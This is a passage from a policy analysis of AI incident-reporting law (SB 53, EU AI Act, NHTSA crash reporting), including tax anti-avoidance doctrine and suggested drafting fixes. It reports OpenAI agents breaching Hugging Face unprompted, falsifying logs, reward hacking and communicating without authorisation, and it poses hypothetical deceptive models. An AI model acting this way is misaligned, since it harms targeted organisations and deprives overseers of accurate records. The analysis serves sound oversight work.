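At the hearing on 10 August, a legislator asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency services office, whether any reports had come in through the state's portal. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". He also said that the companies had disclosed their recent incidents voluntarily and that his office was still evaluating the thresholds (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

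Snow did not explain which threshold he meant, and nobody at the hearing discussed the deception category. The background paper also left it out, describing reportable incidents only in terms of death, injury and $1 billion in damage. The state therefore publicly dismissed the event without addressing the one category that might have covered it, and did so 16 days before the evidence of falsified records came out.

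In September, a spokesperson for the office told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible, because an authority concerned with dangerous models has little to learn from the theft of an AI company's payroll records. But it is a much weaker argument for not reporting the Hugging Face breach, in which the models themselves carried out the attack without any human telling them to. An authority that wants early warning of threatening capabilities would want to know about that breach.

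Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, doubted that SB 53 was working. She told the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, apparently meaning those for computing power and revenue, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said that the law left "gaping holes", but she overstated one of them by applying the threshold of 50 people to loss of control, for which a single bodily injury is enough. She thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under the law. Arnold and Llerena would agree, because the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary.

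State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because the bill could be triggered through "multiple state pathways". He did not identify the pathways in that remark, so the comparison is hard to assess. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

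### A coverage gap, with no sign of gaming

The breach is best described as exposing a coverage gap. California wanted early warning of dangerous capabilities, but its definition did not clearly require a report when a developer's agents attacked another company. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed its conduct, records or classification to avoid reporting. It disclosed its role two days after its security alert, gave outside researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and in August asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

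OpenAI's openness had limits. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI would have risked embarrassment by staying silent. OpenAI also excluded the adequacy of its safeguards and its own response from the researchers' remit. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. According to the same article, SB 53 did not cover that incident either. Staying silent about it would be gaming only if OpenAI had done something to keep it outside the definition.

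### How a less willing developer could use the same words

The exception fits OpenAI's evaluation badly because the evaluation had a narrow purpose. Another developer could begin every test plan by stating that the evaluation is "designed to elicit unexpected behaviour of any kind, including deception and evasion of monitoring". It could then claim the exception for anything an agent did during the test. The statement would be easy to add and might even be true, since a good safety team does want to see unexpected behaviour.

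A developer could also label ordinary work an evaluation. Suppose 500 agents write software for a company every day, and a program scores their work for quality and honesty. The company calls this "continuous evaluation". If one of the agents falsifies its log to hide a security breach, the company can say that this happened during a test for dishonesty. Requiring developers to register evaluations in advance would not prevent this, because the company could register the continuous evaluation. The registration would have to name the behaviour being tested, the systems involved and an end date, and the exception would have to be limited to those.

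The terms a developer uses to classify misbehaviour can also affect what it reports. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the breach: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. These descriptions are useful to engineers, and there is no reason to think OpenAI chose them with SB 53 in mind, but none of them uses the word "deception". A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could adopt a similar list, define deception internally as a false statement to a human employee, and then review the 96 falsified transcripts without recording any cases of deception.

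The condition about "controls or monitoring" gives developers a reason to have less of both. Suppose two companies run the same agent, which takes a forbidden action and tries to hide it. The first company keeps detailed logs, which the agent falsifies, while the second keeps none, so the agent has nothing to falsify. Perhaps only the first company has an incident to report, although the second is less safe. A drafter could avoid this by counting as an incident any forbidden action with effects outside the test environment, whether or not the agent deceived anyone to carry it out.

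A pessimistic risk assessment could help a developer too. If a developer says in June that its model may be able to attack companies without human direction, and the model does so in July, it can argue that the attack confirmed a known risk without increasing it. A developer with an optimistic assessment would find that argument harder to make. SB 53 could remove the difference if its test were whether the event provides significant new evidence that such a risk is real.

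No developer is known to have used any of these methods to avoid a report under SB 53.

### When an outside body runs the test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Its witness at the August hearing explained that an outside partner had run the tests and left the internet connection open by mistake. Claude therefore did not have to break out of anything to reach those systems. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, and the real organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets.

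Nothing in that testimony suggests that Claude deceived Anthropic, so the fourth category would not apply. The other categories would not apply either, because no one was injured. The witness added that one of the models was not a frontier model. If it also falls outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, the law would not have covered it even if it had injured someone.

An outside test could also produce much clearer deception that SB 53 would still not cover. Suppose a government institute gives a developer's model internet access during a test, and the model creates fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code.

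The model deceives the project's maintainer, and the institute is running the test. SB 53 counts deception only if it is "against the frontier developer" and subverts the controls of "its frontier developer". Under this wording, the fake accounts would not count, however obvious the deception.

The institute would not have a duty to report either, because it is not a frontier developer. There is no sign that Anthropic used its outside partner to avoid SB 53, and a law should not discourage independent testing, which is valuable. But a developer that wanted fewer reportable events could send its riskiest tests to a contractor and keep only the results. If a model then deceived the contractor, the developer could say that the model had not deceived the developer itself. A drafter could prevent this by covering deception of anyone who "develops, tests, operates or oversees" the model, and of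 any outsider whom the model affects. The developer would then have to report what it learned from the contractor, and the contract would have to require the contractor to tell the developer.

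## Fixing what the developer must know, when the clock starts and who checks

A contractor can tell a developer only about the incidents it noticed, which limits what the developer can report to an authority. Almost every reporting duty begins when the company learns of an incident, so a company that never learns of one breaks no rule by not reporting it.

This can make it profitable for a developer not to know about incidents. In an invented example, software to monitor a developer's agents costs $1 million a year and would find four reportable incidents a year, each of which costs $2 million to report. With the software, the developer spends $9 million a year. Without it, the developer spends nothing and may never hear of the incidents. These figures leave out the main reason to monitor, which is that a developer has to know about failures to repair them, but the reporting rule still makes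 monitoring nine times as expensive.

### Three clocks for one injury

SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but doesn't define that word. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report an incident as soon as they find a likely causal link to their AI system, and usually no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident.

The General Order's trigger is much earlier. In May 2026 NHTSA kept its definition of "notice", which covers information from "any internal or external source and in any form". News stories, customer complaints, lawsuits and data from the vehicle all count, whether or not the company has verified them. The main exclusion is for a crash that a company knows about only from another company's report under the order, if the first company has nothing to add.

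The following invented case applies each rule's clock to the same event. An AI system controls the robots in a warehouse, and one robot crushes a worker's hand. The injury is assumed to be reportable under all three rules.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The robot injures the worker |
| 3 March | A local newspaper reports the family's claim that the AI system was at fault, and the developer's press office reads it |
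| 10 March | The warehouse sends the developer the hospital record and confirms that the system was running |
| 24 March | The developer's engineers conclude that the system probably caused the injury |
| 14 April | The developer's review board classifies the event as a critical safety incident |

| Rule | What sets the deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| General Order | The newspaper story, plus 5 days | 8 March |
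| EU AI Act | The engineers' conclusion | 24 March |
| SB 53, if discovery means learning the facts | The hospital record, plus 15 days | 25 March |
| SB 53, if discovery means classifying the event | The board's decision, plus 15 days | 29 April |

The first and last dates are 52 days apart. Under the reading of SB 53 that gives the later date, the developer sets its own deadline, because it decides when its board meets. A board that met every three months could delay the report until the summer.

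The AI Act limits this kind of delay, since the report would be due on 25 March even if the engineers had found nothing by then. But a provider could argue that it is not aware of a *serious incident* until it knows that the system led to the harm, because the definition includes that link. On this reading, a provider that never investigated the cause might never start the 15-day clock.

Even under the General Order, the clock starts only once the company has received the information. If the developer's press office had not read the local newspaper, the clock would have started a week later.

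### Crashes the carmaker had not heard about

Something similar happened to Ford in 2024. On 24 February, a Ford using BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, hit a stationary car on a motorway in San Antonio and killed the other car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, reports in *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* that Ford learned of the crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum. A second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March, killed two people. Ford learned of that one on 4 April, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

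At the time, the General Order required a report within one day of learning about a death. Ford told NHTSA of both crashes once it knew of them, so the long delays were consistent with the rule.

Ford was already collecting data from both cars. One of its programs recorded the San Antonio trip until six seconds before the impact but did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed, so it did not alert Ford to a crash. In Philadelphia, the car began an automatic emergency call two seconds after the impact, but the crash data sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on. The NTSB found that Ford had designed its data programs for other purposes, and there is no sign that it left out the airbag signal to avoid reports. But a carmaker that wanted fewer reports could leave the same coverage gap on purpose. Ford's clock for San Antonio started because its own staff were monitoring the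 forum, and a less attentive company would have had longer to report the crash.

By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports on driver-assistance crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had filed 35, and nine carmakers had filed fewer than 10 each. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data sent by the cars, while only one or two of Ford's reports began that way. Better data cannot explain the whole difference, because Tesla's other reports, about 415, still outnumber the 99 from the carmaker with the second most. Tesla's drivers may use the system more. But the NTSB concluded that the reports probably undercount such crashes, and anyone who ranks carmakers by their reports will penalise the one that does the most to detect crashes.

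### Gaps in Tesla's data

Tesla does not learn of every crash either. In its 2024 analysis of Autopilot, NHTSA said that a Tesla can send crash data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. The company mostly receives data only for crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found that Tesla was unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones, because the cars had not reported them.

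NHTSA added that airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021. That figure covers cars of every make, and many of the other 82% were too minor to be reportable, so it does not show what share of Autopilot crashes Tesla captures. NHTSA did not measure that share. The gap in what Tesla captures matters most when someone dies or goes to hospital after a crash in which no airbag deployed. Such a crash is reportable, but Tesla may have to learn of it from the driver, the police or a lawyer.

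### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

Tesla also filed some reports "several months or more" after the crashes, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into the delays on 19 August 2025 (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025). Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed (Claims Journal, 2025).

In October, NHTSA asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash in a list of 123 reports (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). For crashes that Tesla had found through an "internal data process review", the agency also asked when the first employee was told. Those two dates could be months apart if a car's crash message reached a server and nobody looked at it. The definition of notice includes electronic information and vehicle reports, so NHTSA could argue that the clock started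 when the message arrived. Tesla could answer that no person knew about it. A drafter can prevent this dispute by stating that an alert counts as received when it reaches any computer system the company operates.

Tesla had realised that some of its data was not feeding into its crash reports and had begun searching the older records. NHTSA also asked whether that search was finished, which system outages had affected reporting, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper, had killed four people.

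Tesla sent an initial response on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts secret. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since then. The public evidence therefore shows that reports were late, but not whether the cause was a software fault, carelessness or a decision to delay.

In a separate investigation, NHTSA examined how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system copes with glare, fog and dust. The agency wrote in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. One of the crashes it investigated killed a person on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras cannot see properly.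 NHTSA does not state that the report prompted the update, but if it did, an earlier report might have brought the improvement forward by months.

### When only an assessment creates a duty

A developer can also avoid learning how dangerous its model is. Suppose a rule requires developers to report any assessment which finds that their model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model has this ability, a thorough test might have an 80% chance of revealing it and a quick test 20%. The quick test saves the developer money, cuts its chance of having to report by three-quarters, and still produces a document showing that it tested. SB 53's condition of "materially increased catastrophic risk" creates a similar incentive, because a developer that has never measured the risk will find it hard to recognise an increase.

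Few laws require developers to carry out such tests. Schwab and colleagues reviewed twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States or China, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. California partly remedies this by requiring developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models every three months, as Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. Developers must report on this schedule whatever the assessment finds, but they could still make the assessment superficial.

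A drafter can reduce the incentive to avoid thorough tests by requiring the developer to test its model and send the authority the results, whether they are good or bad. The rule should specify when the developer must test, such as before release and after each major round of training, and which tests it must run at a minimum. The developer could then no longer avoid a report by testing less thoroughly.

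### A duty to record and to look

The NTSB proposed a similar approach for cars in April 2026. It asked NHTSA to require new cars with driver assistance to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash (NTSB, 2026). It also asked that these cars record, at minimum, whether the system was available, whether it was on or had not turned on when requested, what alerts it gave the driver, and which faults occurred. Federal law does not currently require cars to record any of this.

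A comparable record for an AI agent would include the model version, the accounts and tools it used, every action that changed something outside its own session, and any alert from a monitoring program. It should also show when logging was switched off or broken, because those gaps would otherwise look the same as periods when the agent did nothing.

Keeping records achieves little if nobody reads them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, submitted in 2026, called the reliance on notice a significant weakness. It proposed that any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its vehicles, or to monitor them, should have to identify and report incidents. This would have covered Ford, which could have added an airbag signal to the data it already collected. But a carmaker could escape this duty by limiting its own technical capability.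 The NTSB's proposal is harder to avoid because every manufacturer would need the same minimum equipment.

For AI developers, a duty to look could mean a few scheduled checks. Staff might review monitoring alerts every day, read complaints and legal claims every week, and search the logs for known kinds of misbehaviour every month. Automated searches and small samples would be enough for most logs, since having employees read every conversation would be expensive and invade users' privacy.

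The law can also treat a company as knowing what it would have learned with reasonable care, an idea called constructive knowledge. By itself, this leaves the company and the authority to argue over what was reasonable. Tying it to the scheduled checks makes the date much easier to establish:

> A developer has notice when an allegation or automatic alert of a reportable event reaches any employee, contractor or computer system working for it. It also has notice of anything a check required by this rule would have revealed, from the date the check was due.

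Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records on 2 March, the developer skips the log search due on 31 March, and the customer complains in June. Under this wording, the clock starts on 31 March, so the developer gains nothing by skipping the search, provided the log still exists to show what the search would have found.

An authority can also start the clock itself. If California's emergency services office forwarded each credible report from the public to the developer, with the sender's identity removed, the developer could not later deny having discovered the incident. The NTSB's enquiry had this effect on Ford after the Philadelphia crash.

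### A short notice, then a full report

A developer cannot know much within a few days, so if the clock starts early, the first report must be short. The General Order lets companies leave unknown details blank. If they receive materially new information on certain points, such as injuries or whether the system was on, they must update the report by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA expects companies to update about 9% of the reports on driver-assistance crashes and 4% of the five-day reports on automated driving. NHTSA rejected the carmakers' request to count the five-day deadline in business days because companies can update their reports later.

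The second stage of this arrangement is weak, however. According to NHTSA's public data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must submit new information it receives but does not have to seek out more. A company could file a nearly empty report, ask no questions, and have nothing to add.

Article 73 of the AI Act also allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. A drafter could give the developer three days to report the date, the system involved, the alleged harm and whether the danger continues. A full report, due within 30 days, would answer a fixed list of questions or explain how the developer tried to answer them. OpenAI could have filed the first report about the Hugging Face breach as soon as it knew that its agents were responsible, and left the question of whether they had deceived it for the full report.

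Companies should also be able to withdraw a mistaken notice easily. If disproved notices stay on a company's public record, its lawyers will advise it not to file until everyone is certain.

### Limits on redacting the narrative

The most useful part of a crash report is often the narrative, a short description of what happened. It is also one of three fields that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey in June 2026, two senators wrote that Tesla was the only company that regularly redacted crash details. They asked why NHTSA allowed Tesla to redact "all details", an overstatement because the other fields remain public.

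NHTSA still receives the full narrative, but redaction prevents researchers, journalists and injured people from checking the company's description against what they know. The public data also gives only the month and year of each date, so outsiders can notice a report that is seven months late but usually not one that is seven days late.

A properly filed confidentiality claim keeps the text confidential until the agency's chief counsel decides on it, so a company benefits from claiming as much as possible. Consumer Reports argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. A drafter could make every claim expire after 60 days unless the authority approves it. The company should also have to submit a public version of the narrative that replaces each confidential detail with a general description, such as "a planned software feature", and leaves the sequence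 of events intact.

### Estimating what nobody reported

NHTSA compares the reports it receives with police records, news stories and consumer complaints to find crashes that companies missed. An authority can use the same kind of comparison to estimate how many incidents are on no list.

Suppose a developer reports 60 incidents in a year, hospitals record 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The developer has reported 30 of the hospitals' 50 incidents, or 60%. If it was equally likely to report the incidents that the hospitals did not see, its 60 reports are 60% of the total:

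total = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 20 are on neither.

The estimate depends on accurate matching. If clerks fail to match five of the 30 shared incidents because the dates or names differ, the estimated total rises to 120. A common incident number, or at least the exact date and place, would prevent many of these errors.

A developer could also distort the estimate by reporting mainly what outsiders already know. Suppose there are 200 incidents, and the developer reports 45 of the 50 on the hospitals' list but only five of the other 150. The formula gives (50 × 50) / 45, or about 56 incidents, so the developer appears to have reported nearly all of them. To avoid this, the authority can estimate the total from two lists that the developer does not control. If hospitals record 50 incidents, police record 40 and 10 appear on both lists,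 the estimate is 200, and the developer's 50 reports are a quarter of that. Even this estimate may be too low, because the worst injuries tend to reach both the hospital and the police.

Outside records are useful only if they show that an AI system was involved. The NTSB noted that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. A hospital may also not know that software influenced a diagnosis. Police and hospital forms should therefore include a question about AI use, and the developer should have to answer investigators' questions about it.

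### Audits and NHTSA's objections to verification

When a model misbehaves on a developer's own servers, there may be no outside list to compare with the developer's reports. An auditor with access to the original logs can instead check a random sample of the events that the developer decided not to report. If the developer excluded 2,000 events and the auditor finds that three in a sample of 100 should have been reported, the best estimate is 60 unreported incidents. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 170, but even the lower figure would justify a closer look. The developer should not choose the sample, and the auditor should also search for events that never reached the developer's list of incidents.

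In 2026, some commenters asked NHTSA to require independent verification of crash reports, including real-time checks by third parties and tamper-resistant digital ledgers. The agency declined, saying that new design standards for hardware or software were outside the scope of a reporting programme. It added that the reports were only one of its sources and that it conducted its own investigations where appropriate. Verification would also add to companies' work and delay reports that are supposed to arrive while the evidence is fresh.

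The argument about delay is convincing against verifying reports before the company files them, but not against having an auditor check a sample six months later. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla is a check of this later kind, and it delayed no report. But the agency selected the 123 reports because the crash dates in them were months old, and that method can detect late reports only after they arrive. To find missing reports, NHTSA depends on outside sources, such as the newspaper story about the four deaths, or on the company's answers.

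### Employees who know

Employees may know about an incident that no outsider could find. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The protection depends on an employee's responsibilities, so it may not cover a billing engineer who happens to find that an agent has falsified its logs. A drafter should protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, and should not require them to prove that the event meets the legal definition, because they will seldom know how many people were hurt or what the developer's lawyers have concluded.

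An employee's internal warning should also count as notice. It already does under the General Order, and Tesla gave "employee verbal notification" as its source for some of the late reports. Under such a rule, an engineer who emails a manager about an incident starts the developer's clock and creates a dated record. If the manager ignores the email, the developer cannot later claim that it learned of the incident only when the authority called.

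## Putting a general standard behind the precise rules

Even with a longer time window and a rule that adds up related incidents, a definition is still a set of precise conditions, and no drafter can foresee every way a developer's lawyers might get around them. Tax authorities have faced this problem for about a century. According to Duff's *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance*, most developed countries have responded by adding a broad anti-abuse doctrine or a general anti-avoidance rule, which can defeat a scheme that satisfies every word of the detailed rules.

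### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm, Monitor. She wanted to sell the shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But American law did not tax shares that an owner received in a corporate "reorganization", which could be a transfer of assets between two companies under the same control.

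So on 18 September Gregory set up a new company, Averill. Three days later her old company transferred the Monitor shares to it, and on 24 September she dissolved Averill and took the shares. She sold them for $133,333.33 and declared a capital gain of about $76,000, which left her with a much smaller tax bill than a dividend would have.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that Gregory had followed the terms of the law, and that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. It asked whether what she did, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended". Averill, the company she had set up, did no business in the six days it existed, so she had not reorganised anything, and she lost. The court did not need proof of a bad motive, because it could judge the scheme by what had happened.

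### The American economic substance test

Later courts developed this reasoning into the economic substance doctrine, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if

it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position AND the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it

with federal income tax left out of both conditions. In an incident definition, each "and" makes it easier to avoid a report. Here the "and" makes avoidance harder, because a scheme that fails either condition loses its tax benefit.

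The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) concerned a scheme that depended on a date, as Lehman's quarter-end scheme did. Liberty Global, a telecommunications group, expected a $2.4 billion gain from selling its stake in a Belgian subsidiary to its own British parent. Under a 2017 law, an American company owed certain taxes on a foreign subsidiary's earnings only if it still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the tax year. Over four days in December 2018, Liberty used internal deals to create $4.8 billion of earnings on paper, then sold the stake before the year ended. The paper earnings escaped tax but still let Liberty treat its gain as a dividend and claim a deduction for all of it.

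Liberty admitted that the internal deals had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose except tax. It argued that the doctrine did not apply to a scheme that followed the literal terms of the code, or to one built from ordinary steps such as choosing how to classify a company. Two of the three judges rejected both arguments. They treated the whole series of deals as one transaction, because otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by including an ordinary step.

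The US Treasury tried to close the gap in 2019 with a retroactive regulation, but the trial court struck it down because the Treasury had issued it without public consultation. The general standard succeeded where this precise fix had failed, but it did not deter Liberty, which went ahead eight years after Congress codified the test.

The third judge, Eid, objected that the law applies the test only where the doctrine is "relevant". She said that using the law's purpose to decide relevance gives the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. Her objection has some force, because Congress left courts to work out from older cases when the doctrine is relevant. A drafter can avoid that dispute by stating when the standard applies and what the detailed rules are for. The Australian Treasury's *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* similarly recommends that tax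 laws state their principles as well as the technical rules that implement them.

### The British double reasonableness test

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, is deliberately narrower. It applies to arrangements with a tax advantage as a main purpose, but only if they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action", a test lawyers call double reasonableness. A judge who thinks an arrangement is unreasonable must still allow it if another sensible person could reasonably take the opposite view. The judge considers whether the result fits the policy behind the tax rules, whether the steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the arrangement was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law.

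The tax authority, HMRC, has to prove its case and must first ask an independent panel for an opinion. The panel published its first opinion in 2017, on a company that had rewarded staff in gold bullion, and concluded that this was not a reasonable course of action.

In incident reporting, this test would catch the hospital-software company that restarts a failing system at minute 55, since nobody could sensibly defend that as a way to run a hospital. It would not catch a developer that sends its riskiest tests to a contractor, because a reasonable person could think outside testing is a good idea. The drafter would need a specific rule for contractors.

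### Making people disclose their schemes

An authority can't apply an anti-avoidance rule to a scheme it doesn't know about. Since 2004 the UK has required promoters of certain tax schemes to disclose them to HMRC, usually within days of offering them to clients. Whether a promoter must disclose a scheme depends on hallmarks, which are outward signs of avoidance. One is that the promoter wants to keep the scheme secret from competitors or from HMRC, and another is that clients would pay a premium fee for it. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which users must put on their tax returns. Because some hallmarks describe how promoters sell a scheme, they can cover schemes that work in a new way.

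The UK's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that disclosure had helped the government close loopholes. But promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and HMRC had about 41,000 open cases involving marketed schemes. Official estimates of the tax lost to avoidance have since fallen considerably. The decline can't be credited to any one measure, because in the same period the government introduced the anti-abuse rule, made users of many schemes pay the disputed tax in advance, and penalised promoters.

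Companies can game a disclosure duty too. From 2010 the US tax authority required large companies to list uncertain tax positions on their returns if they had set money aside for them in their accounts. Erin Towery (2017) compared confidential tax returns with published accounts and found that, after the change, companies set aside less money for uncertain positions but did not claim fewer tax benefits. Some had apparently avoided the disclosure by changing their accounts while keeping the tax positions.

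American law also rewards disclosure with a lower penalty. A taxpayer who fails the economic substance test owes a penalty of 40% of the underpaid tax, or 20% if they disclosed the relevant facts. The disclosure has to come with the tax return, according to an account of the Patel case on Tax Controversy 360, a law firm's blog. So a taxpayer cannot wait to see whether the tax authority notices the scheme before disclosing it.

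### When a vague standard is more certain

John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, argued in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules make the law more certain, as lawyers usually assume, when conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake. Where conduct is complex, changes quickly and involves large economic interests, he thought principles give more certainty, because well-advised companies can use one detailed rule to get around another. He expected the best results from binding principles supported by non-binding rules that serve as examples. Kaplow favors standards for events that rarely occur, while Braithwaite's argument depends on how complicated an event is and who gains from disputing it.

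On this view, a precise rule suits the timing of a crash, and a principle suits the behaviour of software agents. But Braithwaite would go further than most drafters of reporting rules would want. If the 30 seconds in the General Order were only an example, carmakers and the road safety agency would have to argue over individual crashes that the fixed limit now settles. It seems better to keep precise triggers binding and add a binding standard for the events they miss.

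Some of the evidence for this view comes from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for them, such as a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) write in *The Politics of Legalism* that they first thought inspectors could not apply such vague standards consistently. To test this, they had an experienced nurse inspect homes at the same time as a government team, without discussing the standards with the team. They approached 50 homes, and only one refused. The nurse and the team separately rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action.

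They agreed on whether a home was homelike in 88% of cases, and in 94% after comparing notes. Their total scores for each home had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half of the homes passed, so the high agreement was not just a result of nearly every home passing. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concluded from these results and their observation of American inspections that the broad Australian standards were more reliable than the detailed American ones.

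However, the inspectors saw the homes for themselves and had no reason to prefer one rating, whereas a developer deciding whether to report its own incident has an obvious reason not to. The study also compared raters only within the same state, and the researchers believed there were serious inconsistencies between states. A vague reporting standard could likewise be interpreted differently in California, New York and Illinois, even if all three used the same words.

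### Do accountants report more faithfully under principles?

Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) tested how vagueness affects people who have a reason to prefer one answer. In two experiments, experienced preparers of company accounts decided whether to show a lease as debt. Some applied a precise standard with numerical cut-offs, like the old 90% test, and others applied a less precise one. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to take the aggressive option of keeping the lease off the balance sheet. The researchers also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee restrained preparers with the precise standard but made little difference to the others.

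In Jamal and Tan's (2010) experiment with financial managers, however, a principle reduced aggressive reporting only if the company's auditor also cared about principles, rather than mainly checking compliance with rules. Both studies used hypothetical cases, so nobody risked a real bonus or a fine. Still, the second result suggests that a standard will do little if the authority mainly checks reports against the precise rules. Drawing on the 2008 crisis, Ford similarly concludes in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* that principles are risky without an effective regulator to enforce them.

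### Cunningham's objection

Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, argues that the labels "rules-based" and "principles-based" can describe a single provision but not a whole system. American securities law, for example, combines a broad ban on fraud with detailed lists of what companies must disclose. Directors' duties are written in vague terms, but courts have applied them so often that they now work partly like rules. Many people used the labels for whole systems after Enron collapsed, blaming America's "rules-based" accounting and praising the "principles-based" systems of other countries. Cunningham suspects that officials often call their system principles-based to promote it over a competitor's.

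This is a good objection to the slogan, but not to a law that deliberately combines precise rules with a general standard. It does show that a standard becomes more precise with each ruling on a borderline incident. The authority therefore has to remain free to apply the standard to facts that no ruling has covered. Picciotto would also object to relying on a single general clause, since he recommends combining principles with detailed rules throughout the tax code. For incident reporting, that means stating the purpose of each element next to its number or list.

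### An anti-avoidance clause for incident reports

A drafter could adapt the tax rules like this:

> A developer must report an event that would have met a listed trigger if not for an arrangement whose main effect was to avoid that trigger. An arrangement includes any policy, design, contract, classification or series of steps.

The clause refers to effect rather than purpose because English claimants had trouble proving why engineers had chosen a thermal window. The words "series of steps" come from the American test and prevent a developer from defending each step separately. The word "main" keeps the clause from covering ordinary decisions that happen to reduce the number of reports.

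An authority would judge the main effect by comparing what the arrangement did for safety or service with what it did to reporting. Suppose the hospital-software company restarted its system at minute 55 in 40 outages last year. In four, the restart fixed the fault, but in the other 36 the system failed again within minutes. The main effect of the restarts was to keep outages below 60 minutes, so the company would have to report any of the 36 that would have lasted longer without the restart.

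| Arrangement | Its other effects | Reportable under the clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart at minute 55 | Cures few faults | Yes |
| Recording one attack on 20 hospitals as 20 incidents | None | Yes, if together they meet a trigger |
| Driving software that hands back control seven seconds before a collision | May give the driver time to react | Only if it prevents few crashes |
| Dangerous tests run by a contractor | Independent expertise | Probably not |
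| Emergency staff who work hardest near the threshold | Less harm | No |

The authority should have to show that the arrangement kept the event outside the definition. The developer should then have to prove any other benefit it relies on, because it may be the only party with the data to do so. In the driving software example, only the carmaker has the data to show how many crashes the early handover prevented.

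The authority also has to find out about arrangements. A developer could disclose each year any arrangement that involves a software setting or policy using a number from the reporting rule, a contract restricting what a customer or contractor may tell the authority, or an adviser whose fee depends on avoiding reports. Disclosure would not be an admission of wrongdoing, and it could halve the penalty if the arrangement later failed. Adding "any arrangement the developer considers doubtful" to this list would be risky, because Towery's findings suggest that developers could respond by no longer recording their doubts.

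### A catch-all for events nobody foresaw

The anti-avoidance clause would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI did not arrange anything to keep it outside SB 53. A coverage gap of that kind needs a second standard:

> A developer must also report any event that would significantly change a reasonable regulator's view of the risk from its systems, given what the developer has already told the authority.

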